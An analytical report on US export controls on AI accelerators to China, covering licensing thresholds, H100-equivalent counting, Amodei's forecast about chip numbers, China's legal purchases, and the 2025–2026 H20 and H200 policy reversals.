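# Can US export controls keep China from reaching hundreds of thousands of AI accelerators?

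## What do the export controls restrict, and how are accelerators counted?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale to China of AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, and of much of what a country needs to make its own. Exporters must apply for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. BIS has generally presumed that it will refuse licences for the strongest chips bound for China. It justified the controls on military grounds in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), arguing that advanced models could help China design and use weapons of mass destruction, autonomous weapons and advanced conventional arms. Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign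 Relations, describes the goal more broadly, as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale.

In early 2025, defenders of the export controls argued that China could get tens of thousands of advanced accelerators but not hundreds of thousands or millions. Whether they were right depends on which ways of getting them the rules block and on how accelerators are counted, since some do more than fifteen times as much arithmetic as others.

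### The parts of an accelerator and who makes them

"Chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that holds several dies. Here, "accelerator" means the package. One or more logic dies at its centre do the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory dies, sits beside them, holding the model's data and feeding it to the logic. Both rest on an interposer, usually another slice of silicon, whose dense wiring carries data between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, puts the largest practical logic die at about 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more silicon place several dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators join two large logic dies to eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 910C also has two logic dies, so counting logic dies instead of packages doubles the total.

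Nvidia and Huawei design accelerators, and foundries make the dies. TSMC in Taiwan, the most advanced foundry, makes Nvidia's, and SMIC is the leading foundry in China. Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea are major suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the Chinese memory company CXMT is trying to catch up. TSMC or a specialist packaging company then assembles the parts. All these firms rely on chipmaking machines that come mostly from American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers. A Chinese-branded accelerator can therefore contain many foreign parts. According to Epoch AI, a teardown of Huawei's 910C found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix.

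### Where each control bites

The best-known control covers finished chips. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required licences for advanced chips and computers containing them. A chip needed a licence only if it passed both a threshold for arithmetic performance and one for the speed of its links to other chips, set at 600 gigabytes per second (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). Nvidia could therefore go on selling chips without a licence by slowing their links, while keeping nearly all their arithmetic performance. BIS closed that gap a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the link-speed threshold. The 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries from which chips might travel on to China,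 and to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it takes delivery.

Controls on chipmaking equipment act several steps earlier in the supply chain. They also date from October 2022, and BIS widened them in December 2024 to cover 24 more types of equipment and three types of software tool, according to a law firm's summary, Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024). Equipment controls limit how many good dies Chinese foundries can make in later years and how densely they can pack transistors, but they do not immediately reduce the number of accelerators available. According to McGuire, these restrictions have kept SMIC at "7-nanometre" manufacturing, a generation that Nvidia last used for the A100 accelerator of 2020.

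A Chinese designer might get around the equipment problem by sending its design to TSMC. The US foreign direct product rule applies American law to a chip made abroad if the factory depends on American technology, software or tools, as advanced factories do. TSMC therefore needs a US licence to make an accelerator above the thresholds for a Chinese customer. But a foundry may never see the finished product. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat a product with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM as a warning sign. By January 2025 BIS had concluded that this was too easy to evade, because a customer could order a die just under the limit and have a packaging company build it into something well over it. Its new rule required a licence for advanced logic chips going anywhere in the world, unless the designer or the packaging company was on an approved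 list or the designer met certain other conditions. By then, TSMC had already made large numbers of Ascend dies that ended up with Huawei.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through its rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Thompson Hine notes that the control also covers certain foreign-made HBM, without which it would achieve little. The rule restricts memory with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the package. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that China can generally still buy the old HBM2 standard, but that the rule restricts HBM2E and everything newer. The rule exempts memory already packaged with a logic die, because the chip thresholds cover that product. A Chinese company may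 therefore be able to buy an Nvidia accelerator containing HBM that it could not buy separately for a Chinese accelerator. The shortage of HBM sold separately has since become a main limit on Huawei's output.

The Entity List applies to named companies rather than to particular goods or services. A supplier needs a licence to send a listed company items under US jurisdiction, often including items that other Chinese buyers can get without one. Huawei has been on the list since 2019, and in 2020 the US government cut it off from TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added 13 Chinese entities involved in developing advanced chips in October 2023, 140 entities in December 2024 and another 16 in January 2025. However, changing a company's name is easier than changing a chip's performance, and BIS itself reported persistent evasion through intermediaries and shell companies.

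The controls have left remote access to accelerators largely open. A Chinese company that may not own an H100, Nvidia's leading accelerator of 2023 and 2024, can rent time on one in another country over a network. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security barred unlicensed deliveries to Chinese-owned data centres abroad because Chinese companies might train models there. It did not restrict renting from other companies' data centres, and only asked the public what further rules might be warranted. McGuire, who wants the controls kept, says Chinese companies may rent American chips through the cloud but may not own and operate them. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, calls the controls on remote access "weak-to-nonexistent".

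### How the rules measure a chip

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS uses a number called total processing performance (TPP). The 2023 rule defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third, which is the basic step in AI arithmetic. The industry counts that step as two operations, so the formula multiplies by 2. The bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips can usually do twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and multiplying by the bit length cancels the difference. In the rule's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give a TPP of 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. Exporters must exclude the higher speeds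 that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero.

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure already includes the factor of 2, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H20, a version that Nvidia cut down for the Chinese market, performs 296 trillion, so its TPP is 296 × 8 = 2,368.

The 2023 rule combines TPP with "performance density", which is TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimetres. Without a density test, a designer could stay under any TPP limit by selling small, fast chips that buyers use in larger numbers. The strictest controls apply to data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A lower band covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density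 from 3.2 up to 5.92. Exporters of data-centre chips in the lower band could notify BIS and wait 25 days for an objection instead of seeking a full licence.

The H100 is more than three times over the top limit. The H20 comes in 32 points below the 2,400 line, and because Nvidia spread its modest performance over a full-sized die of 814 square millimetres, its density is only about 2.9. It therefore missed both bands. (The government later made its own decisions about particular chips, stopping H20 sales in April 2025 and agreeing that December to allow the far stronger H200.)

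### Adding unlike chips together

Regulators use TPP to sort chips for licensing, while analysts mostly count total accelerators in H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, divides a chip's peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used accelerator in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit arithmetic because the big developers now commonly train and run models with it. An H20 counts as 296 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.15 H100e. Dividing the H20's TPP by the H100's gives the same answer, and the two methods also agree for most other chips.

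Applied to equal numbers of four accelerators that matter for China, the conversion factors in ChinaTalk's count give very different amounts of computing power:

| Accelerator | 100,000 of them equal | Number needed for 100,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 15,000 H100e | about 670,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 34,000 H100e | about 300,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 77,000 H100e | about 130,000 |
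| Nvidia B200 | about 250,000 H100e | 40,000 |

Forty thousand smuggled B200s provide more peak computing power than half a million legally delivered H20s. A country can therefore have hundreds of thousands of chips without having hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents (H100e), or the reverse.

The Huawei rows are less certain than they look. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) reports published 16-bit ratings for 910B variants ranging from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so 100,000 of them would convert to between 28,000 and 40,000 H100e. It reports finding no published 8-bit rating for the 910C and assumes twice the 16-bit rating.

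Even with perfect specifications, H100e would measure only peak arithmetic performance. It leaves out memory capacity and bandwidth, networking, and software. Networking matters because thousands of accelerators working on one job spend part of their time waiting for each other. Software determines how much of the peak a programmer can reach. Epoch AI considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's and expects the real gap between the two companies' chips to be wider than the gap in H100e.

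A total in H100e, by contrast, understates what a country with many H20s can do for its users. A language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the accelerator has to read the model's parameters from memory again. If the parameters fill 70 gigabytes, the H20, whose memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, can read them about 57 times a second. The H100, at 3.35 terabytes per second, can read them about 48 times. So the H20 can be faster for a single user waiting on a reply, even though it has only 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic capacity. Its advantage shrinks when an operator serves many users in one batch, because they share each reading of the parameters and arithmetic becomes the limit again. It also shrinks in the first stage of a reply, when the model processes the user's request, and in training, which needs a great deal of arithmetic as well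 as bandwidth. ChinaTalk still judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for running models.

### A country, a company or a cluster

Accelerator counts can be confusing because they differ in the unit they use and in whose chips they cover. The broadest counts cover the whole country, which is relevant to how much AI all its companies and agencies can run. Even these totals can differ, because analysts must decide whether to include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk includes them, along with legal imports, smuggled chips and domestic production.

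A single company's fleet is smaller than China's total, but it matters more for whether that company can keep up with OpenAI or Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* estimates the computing power that leading developers use and distinguishes it from what they own, since a developer may rent most of its accelerators and a cloud company may rent out many of its own.

The narrowest count includes only the accelerators in a single cluster, which are networked so that they can work on the same job. Training a large model is easiest when all the chips are in one place. By this standard, "hundreds of thousands" was an extreme figure when the argument began. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that systems of more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, and cites xAI's Colossus, with 200,000, as an example of the scale companies had reached by 2024. China could own a million accelerators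 and still have no cluster close to that size if a hundred companies held 10,000 each.

The size of China's largest cluster depends not only on how many chips the country has, but also on who gets them and where they put them. McGuire gives an example in warning against selling H200s. If China imported three million in a year and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split them equally, each would have 750,000. If each then put its whole share in one building, each cluster would be nearly three times the size of Colossus, which by then held the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. The arithmetic is correct, but the equal split and the single building are both assumptions, and without them we can infer little about the largest cluster from the national total.

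## Why did some expect China to be held to tens of thousands of chips?

The expectation comes mainly from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude. In early 2025 he argued that China could get a few tens of thousands of advanced chips despite the controls, but that good enforcement could keep it from getting millions. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would benefit if they had fewer chips.

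Amodei first called for stronger controls on 6 January 2025 in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, which he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. Two weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. DeepSeek had reported spending only $5.6 million on training V3, the model from which it built R1. Within a week DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares had also fallen by about 17 per cent. Some commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing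 power.

Amodei replied in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), and then in an interview with ChinaTalk.

### The argument

His case comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost all things will need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
2. Huawei and other Chinese manufacturers cannot supply those chips in that period.
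3. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but can hardly hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.
4. Well-enforced export controls therefore decide whether China gets millions of chips.

Amodei argued that DeepSeek's low costs don't undercut the claim that AI will need millions of chips, because developers spend whatever they save on making a better model. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of important coding tasks, one that costs $10 million 40 per cent, and one that costs $100 million 60 per cent. If training became twice as efficient, a developer could reach 40 per cent for $5 million. But he argued that better models are so valuable that the developer would spend $10 million or more anyway. Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold each year, which put DeepSeek's V3 roughly on trend. He judged it close in performance to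 American models seven to ten months older, at a good deal less cost.

Amodei and Pottinger argued that Huawei's Ascend accelerators were much less capable than Nvidia's best and that China might be unable to make enough of them. As evidence of scarcity, they pointed to the lack of any noteworthy Ascend cluster outside China. They also cited the head of ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, who expected the equipment controls to leave China 10 to 15 years behind. Amodei accepted in the ChinaTalk interview that China would probably catch up over such a period, but he thought this almost irrelevant because the critical years would be 2026 and 2027, or 2030 at the latest.

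Anthropic later stated the Huawei premise more cautiously. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (April 2025) conceded that the newest Chinese products were "nominally competitive with American chips on a compute basis", and put more weight than before on low factory yields, immature software and the extra electricity that Huawei's systems use. If that is right, the premise depends more on how many Ascend chips Huawei can make than on how good each one is.

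Smuggling a billion dollars of chips could go unnoticed among ordinary trade, but smuggling tens of billions should leave traces in shipping records, company accounts and Nvidia's sales figures. Amodei added that a million chips might also be physically hard to smuggle. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, made the same point about concealment in early 2025 on the Lex Fridman Podcast, in *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, agreed that nobody could smuggle $10 billion of chips, but he did not think this limit held China to tens of thousands. In the same answer, he estimated that 200,000 to 300,000 had reached China through other countries in 2024.

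Amodei's conclusion doesn't follow from these premises alone, because China can also buy chips legally or rent them abroad, as he knew. He wanted the government to ban the H20, which Nvidia could still sell to China at the time, and the op-ed called for limits on data centres in countries that Chinese shell companies might use. He was less worried about Chinese companies renting American chips, because the United States could cut off access at once, but he thought it would eventually have to stop large-scale renting too. He therefore made his forecast conditional, writing that if the government closed the loopholes fast enough, it "may be able to prevent China from getting millions of chips".

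He cared about the number because he expected it to determine who had the most powerful AI. If China got millions of chips, both it and the United States would have such systems, and he feared that China would put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China didn't get them, the United States and its allies would lead, at least for a time. He told ChinaTalk that the lead could last at most about two years, and that American developers might spend six months of it making their own systems safe.

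### Between tens of thousands and millions

Amodei thought China could get "a few tens of thousands of chips" and believed the controls were not "ever designed to prevent" that. He hoped China could not get millions, the level at which he thought the danger began. He did not set a threshold at hundreds of thousands, so that figure is an interpretation of his argument.

Amodei's dollar figures give this claim some support. He put the cost of 50,000 Hopper chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, the $10 billion that he thought would be hard to hide would buy 500,000 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent $1.6 billion on servers. Spread over the same 50,000 chips, that comes to $32,000 each, and $10 billion would buy about 310,000. At either price, smuggling should become hard to conceal somewhere in the hundreds of thousands of chips. But Amodei did not say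 whether he meant $10 billion in one year or over several. A trade of $2 billion a year would reach $10 billion in five years without coming near that amount in any single year.

In the interview, he also applied the limit to "DeepSeek or any other Chinese company", whereas in the essay he had applied the limit of a few tens of thousands of chips to China as a whole. Under a per-company limit, ten companies could have 50,000 chips each, which would give China half a million.

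The best-known estimate in the tens of thousands covered only smuggling. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), the Center for a New American Security estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they set out to. It studied possible smuggling routes, assumed that BIS would keep roughly its existing enforcement budget, and simulated how many chips would get through. Under different plausible assumptions, the simulations gave anything from hundreds to hundreds of thousands a year. The top of that range was about 4 per cent of the AI chips that the centre expected the world to produce in 2025. Even the central estimate could add up to more than 100,000 chips within a few years.

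*The Rise of DeepSeek* (2025), a commentary from the research organisation RAND, described Chinese data centres as having "tens of thousands" of chips. It argued that they still ran on chips from before the restrictions, while American companies were building data centres with hundreds of thousands. The commentary compared individual data centres at one point in time and gave no upper limit on how many chips China as a whole could own.

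Not everyone agreed that tens of thousands were tolerable. CNAS wanted enforcement to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below the thousands or tens of thousands it said one developer needed to build a model at the frontier of 2023. The rules contain no allowance for the first 50,000 H100s. Amodei's statement is best read as a judgement about what controls can achieve in practice and which quantities would matter by 2026.

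### DeepSeek's 50,000 chips

Reports about how many chips DeepSeek itself had explain why Amodei chose these numbers. If a company with 50,000 chips had nearly matched American developers, he could say that he would have expected the controls to let through about that many.

The count came from SemiAnalysis. In *DeepSeek Debates* (2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues wrote that they believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They reported orders for many more H20s, which would have to make up most of the rest. The H800 is an H100 with slowed links and counts the same, so the conversion to H100-equivalents is simple:

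| Chip | Reported number | Could Nvidia sell it to China? | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 10,000 | No | about 10,000 |
| H800 | about 10,000 | Until the October 2023 rule | about 10,000 |
| H20 | about 30,000, if it makes up the remainder | Until April 2025 | about 4,500 |
| Total | about 50,000 | | about 24,500 |

The reported fleet therefore had only about half the computing power of 50,000 H100s. Amodei had said "50,000 H100's" in interviews and corrected the mistake in the essay. He still estimated that DeepSeek had only two to three times fewer chips than the major American AI companies or xAI's Colossus cluster. Counting an H20 as equal to an H100 understates the gap, as does comparing DeepSeek's whole fleet with a single cluster. According to Patel and colleagues, DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and kept them in more than one place.

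The mix also makes DeepSeek a weaker example of what smugglers can hide. About four fifths of these chips were legal for Nvidia to sell to China when they were shipped. Only the H100s must have been smuggled or bought through a shell company abroad. At $20,000 to $32,000 each, 10,000 of them would have cost $200 million to $320 million. The case shows, at most, that a company could conceal a few hundred million dollars' worth of banned chips.

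Even that is uncertain. DeepSeek has publicly described only 10,000 older A100s, which High-Flyer bought in 2021, and about 2,000 H800s used to train V3. Amodei wrote that he could not be sure the larger figure was true, and he told ChinaTalk that "None of this is confirmed". He was relying on SemiAnalysis, as was Anthropic when it wrote to the government that April, so their statements add no independent evidence. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the export controls. According to the Deccan Herald, a senior US official said in 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a newer model on Blackwell chips, which it could not legally buy, but would not explain how the government knew.

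The $5.6 million figure that made DeepSeek famous is easier to check, but it covers only V3's final training run. Gregory Allen of CSIS explained in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee that it assumes a price of $2 for each hour on one H800. That makes about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly two months on 2,000 chips. The figure excludes hundreds of earlier experiments, the later stages of training and the cost of running the model for users. A company may thus need many times more chips than it uses to train a famous model. In an extreme case, Patel noted on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s after disclosing purchases of more than 400,000 chips, most of which served its other products.

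### Objections to the premises

In *AI Geopolitics debate!* (2025), Gary Marcus, a writer on AI and founder of two AI companies, rejected the claim about millions of chips, arguing that nobody knows how many such a system would need. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, and he thought the right software might need only hundreds of GPUs, or even dozens. He took DeepSeek as evidence that large gains in efficiency were still possible. He called 2026 and 2027 made-up dates and offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that AI would not be smarter than almost all humans by the end of 2027. He also observed that the controls Amodei wanted would help Amodei's company.

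Marcus is right that Amodei stated a forecast as if it were a fact. The brain shows that intelligence can run on little power, but not that engineers will find an equally efficient method in the next few years. Amodei's argument holds even if only the first developers to reach that level of intelligence need millions of chips. The bet would test his date but not his estimate of the number of chips. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, described a slower version of the same trend, from about 25,000 GPUs to train GPT-4 to perhaps millions by 2030. If the slower version is right, the controls would have to hold for longer, and Chinese factories would have more time to improve.

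Amodei also didn't make clear what the millions of chips were for. He wrote that several American companies would each have the number required, which suggests he meant all of a company's chips, including those used for experiments and for serving customers. But he then asked whether China as a country could get millions. If a single developer needs millions, a national total of two million spread over many companies would not be enough.

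Another objection is that China could steal a trained model. A model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file doesn't need the chips used to train it. Jordan Schneider, the ChinaTalk interviewer, reminded Amodei of his earlier view that a state would succeed if it made stealing weights its top priority. Amodei answered that keeping states out for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from the US government and from AI models that were good at cybersecurity. He said Anthropic's security was then two levels below the lowest level that it intended to withstand theft by states. He also said that running a stolen model would not be very difficult, but that using it to develop the next one would be much harder.

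Theft seriously weakens the claim that China could not have the most powerful models without millions of chips. It does less to weaken the claim that the number of chips would limit how much China could use them, because every copy of a model needs accelerators to run on. According to Patel, DeepSeek had too few chips to serve its own model in early 2025, so it stopped accepting new users and answered existing ones very slowly. A country with tens of thousands of accelerators could run a stolen model for a weapons laboratory or a team of hackers, but not for its whole economy.

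Later evidence also casts doubt on the premises about Huawei and smuggling. The Institute for Progress reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese companies, so Huawei's supply did not depend on Chinese factories alone. US prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI. If the charge is true, one scheme exceeded the amount Amodei thought could be hidden, though it was eventually discovered.

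### What would refute each premise

Amodei's forecast was conditional on good enforcement, so China could reach a million chips without proving him wrong. If the United States licensed the sales, that condition would not be met and his premises would remain untested. Smuggling would test them, because he claimed that a very large trade would be too visible to continue. That claim would be wrong if smugglers hid such a trade, and weaker if officials could see it and still did not stop it.

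| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The most capable AI needs millions of chips, in 2026 or 2027 | A developer builds such a system with a fleet of tens of thousands. If none exists by the end of 2027, only the date is wrong. |
| Chinese manufacturers cannot supply them in that period | By the end of 2027, Chinese factories have produced accelerators worth a million H100e or more, without dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. |
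| Smugglers cannot hide $10 billion of trade | Investigators find that chips worth $10 billion or more reached China before the authorities noticed. |
| Well-enforced controls decide whether China gets millions | China gets them although the United States has closed the legal, smuggling and rental routes, or fails to get them although the United States lets it buy freely. |

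## How many accelerators has China been allowed to buy?

Between 2020 and 2025, Chinese customers legally bought nearly two million foreign accelerators, equivalent to about 460,000 H100e. ChinaTalk based this figure largely on Epoch AI's sales data and gives a 90 per cent range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. ChinaTalk is most confident in this part of its estimate of China's computing power, because the sellers are public companies whose filings show much of what they sold. Most of the uncertainty is about the A100. Nvidia designed later models specifically for the Chinese market, but it sold the A100 worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share.

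| Accelerator | Period of legal sale | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| AMD MI250X | to October 2022 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Nvidia A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | after October 2023, to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI308X | same period as the H20 | 32,500 | 22,000 |
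| Total | | about 1,966,000 | about 463,000 |

AMD, Nvidia's nearest rival, accounts for very few of the accelerators China has been allowed to buy. Google and Amazon tie their accelerators to their own cloud platforms, and Intel's Gaudi has no confirmed Chinese buyers.

ChinaTalk's conversion for the MI308X looks too high. It counts each chip as 0.66 of an H100, which implies a TPP of about 10,500. That is more than twice the level at which the 2023 rule required a licence, so AMD could hardly have sold such a chip without one. Correcting the figure would lower the total by no more than about 20,000 H100e.

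By October 2023, before Nvidia had sold any H20s, China had legally bought about 438,000 accelerators, equivalent to 218,000 H100s. So "tens of thousands" was already too low for the national total when Amodei wrote in January 2025, and could only describe banned chips or a single company's fleet.

### The flaw in the 2022 rule

The October 2022 rule aimed to stop sales of the A100 and anything stronger, but it covered only chips that had both high arithmetic performance and fast links to other chips. In theory, that would let Chinese companies buy chips for small jobs while denying them good training clusters.

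Nvidia slowed the chip-to-chip links of the A100 and H100 and sold the results as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk calls them "barely downgraded" and blames poorly designed controls. The A800's total processing performance (TPP) works out to about 5,000 and the H800's to about 15,800, so the TPP threshold of 4,800 that BIS used from 2023 would have covered both, regardless of link speed.

The slower links also did less harm than the rule relied on. Engineers can keep a chip calculating while its data is in transit and reduce how much data it sends. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s. A company that only runs a finished model loses even less, because each copy often needs just a few linked chips.

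BIS could not refuse a licence that exporters did not need, so it had to write a new rule. That rule took effect on 17 November 2023, more than thirteen months after the first, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. If BIS had only deleted the link-speed threshold, some gaming cards would have needed licences, because they can be strong at arithmetic despite having slow links. BIS therefore added an exemption for consumer chips, alongside the density test and the lower band.

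Drafting all this probably explains part of the delay. Press reports at the time expected BIS to update its thresholds at least once a year from then on, but even with yearly updates, a chip designer would have months to sell whatever the current rules allow. In the year this loophole stayed open, Chinese customers bought about 237,000 A800s and H800s. Those chips make up an eighth of the chips sold legally in ChinaTalk's count, but a third of the computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e).

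### Weaker chips in larger numbers

The 2023 rule made each legal chip much weaker, since an H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H800's arithmetic performance, but buyers made up for this by ordering more. China received about 13,000 H100e a month from the A800 and H800 over the year or so in which Nvidia could sell them, and about 12,000 a month from the H20 over the eighteen months from October 2023 to April 2025. The true H20 pace was higher if Nvidia needed some of that time to bring the chip to market. The stricter rule therefore left the legal flow roughly unchanged in peak arithmetic performance. The flow may well have increased for running models, where the H20's fast memory counts for more.

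China could fall further behind even if it legally bought the same number of accelerators each year. According to McGuire, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company would make four to five million AI chips in 2025, twice as many as in 2024. Newer chips were also more powerful. China's legal purchases were therefore a shrinking share of the computing power Nvidia sold, even while they added hundreds of thousands of accelerators to the country's total.

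### Reversals in Washington and Beijing

In April 2025 the Trump administration ended sales of Nvidia's H20 to China by requiring a licence for that chip, without changing the general thresholds. Nvidia had been selling about 83,000 H20s a month in China. At that pace, a three-month halt would have kept out about 250,000 accelerators, or 37,000 H100 equivalents, though smuggled chips replaced some of them. In July the administration agreed to allow H20 sales again.

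Beijing then refused to let Chinese companies import the H20. McGuire, writing after the US decided in December 2025 to allow sales of a better chip, called the refusal "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He argued that Chinese companies were so short of computing power that Beijing could have had little other reason to turn H20s away, unless it overestimated how many chips China's own factories could make.

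That better chip was the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. On 8 December the administration announced that it would approve H200 sales to China. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so it counts as one H100e, and its memory is faster. It has 20 per cent more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip designed for China, which President Trump had declined to sell. McGuire attributes the decision on the H200 partly to a belief that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, which would make the controls less useful. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, also mentions Trump's summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

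The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the new policy into law in January. The bureau now reviews applications to sell the H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Sales to China must not take foundry capacity away from chips for US customers, and Nvidia may ship to China and Macau no more than half as many H200s as it ships for use in the United States. Military users remain excluded, and Chinese buyers must screen their own customers to keep prohibited companies from using the chips remotely. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but chips bound for China go through the United States, which charges a 25 per cent tariff on them.

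Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. But on 14 July he told Congress that there had been only "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent began receiving chips in August, and by mid-November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

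By then the main obstacle was Beijing. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). This counts against McGuire's view that Beijing turned down H20s only to get something better, because it should then have welcomed H200s once Washington offered them. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but the Reuters report has a simpler explanation. It says the government wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology, even if that causes a shortage.

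On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Colette Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before, said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She did not say why shipments had stopped, or for how long. Nvidia also left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Its new chair, Harvey Jones, spoke only in general terms of national security "making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). The stockpile may explain the decision, since Nvidia would gain little by sending more chips while Beijing kept the border closed to them.

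Nvidia can afford the loss. It reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the same quarter, of which licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent. According to McGuire, China provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

One day before Kress spoke, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a new rule, but it mainly concerns chips outside China. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. It took effect on 19 November.

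The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes four changes. The most important one requires a licence to send advanced accelerators to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H100s or 5,100 H20s. The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting chips among them.

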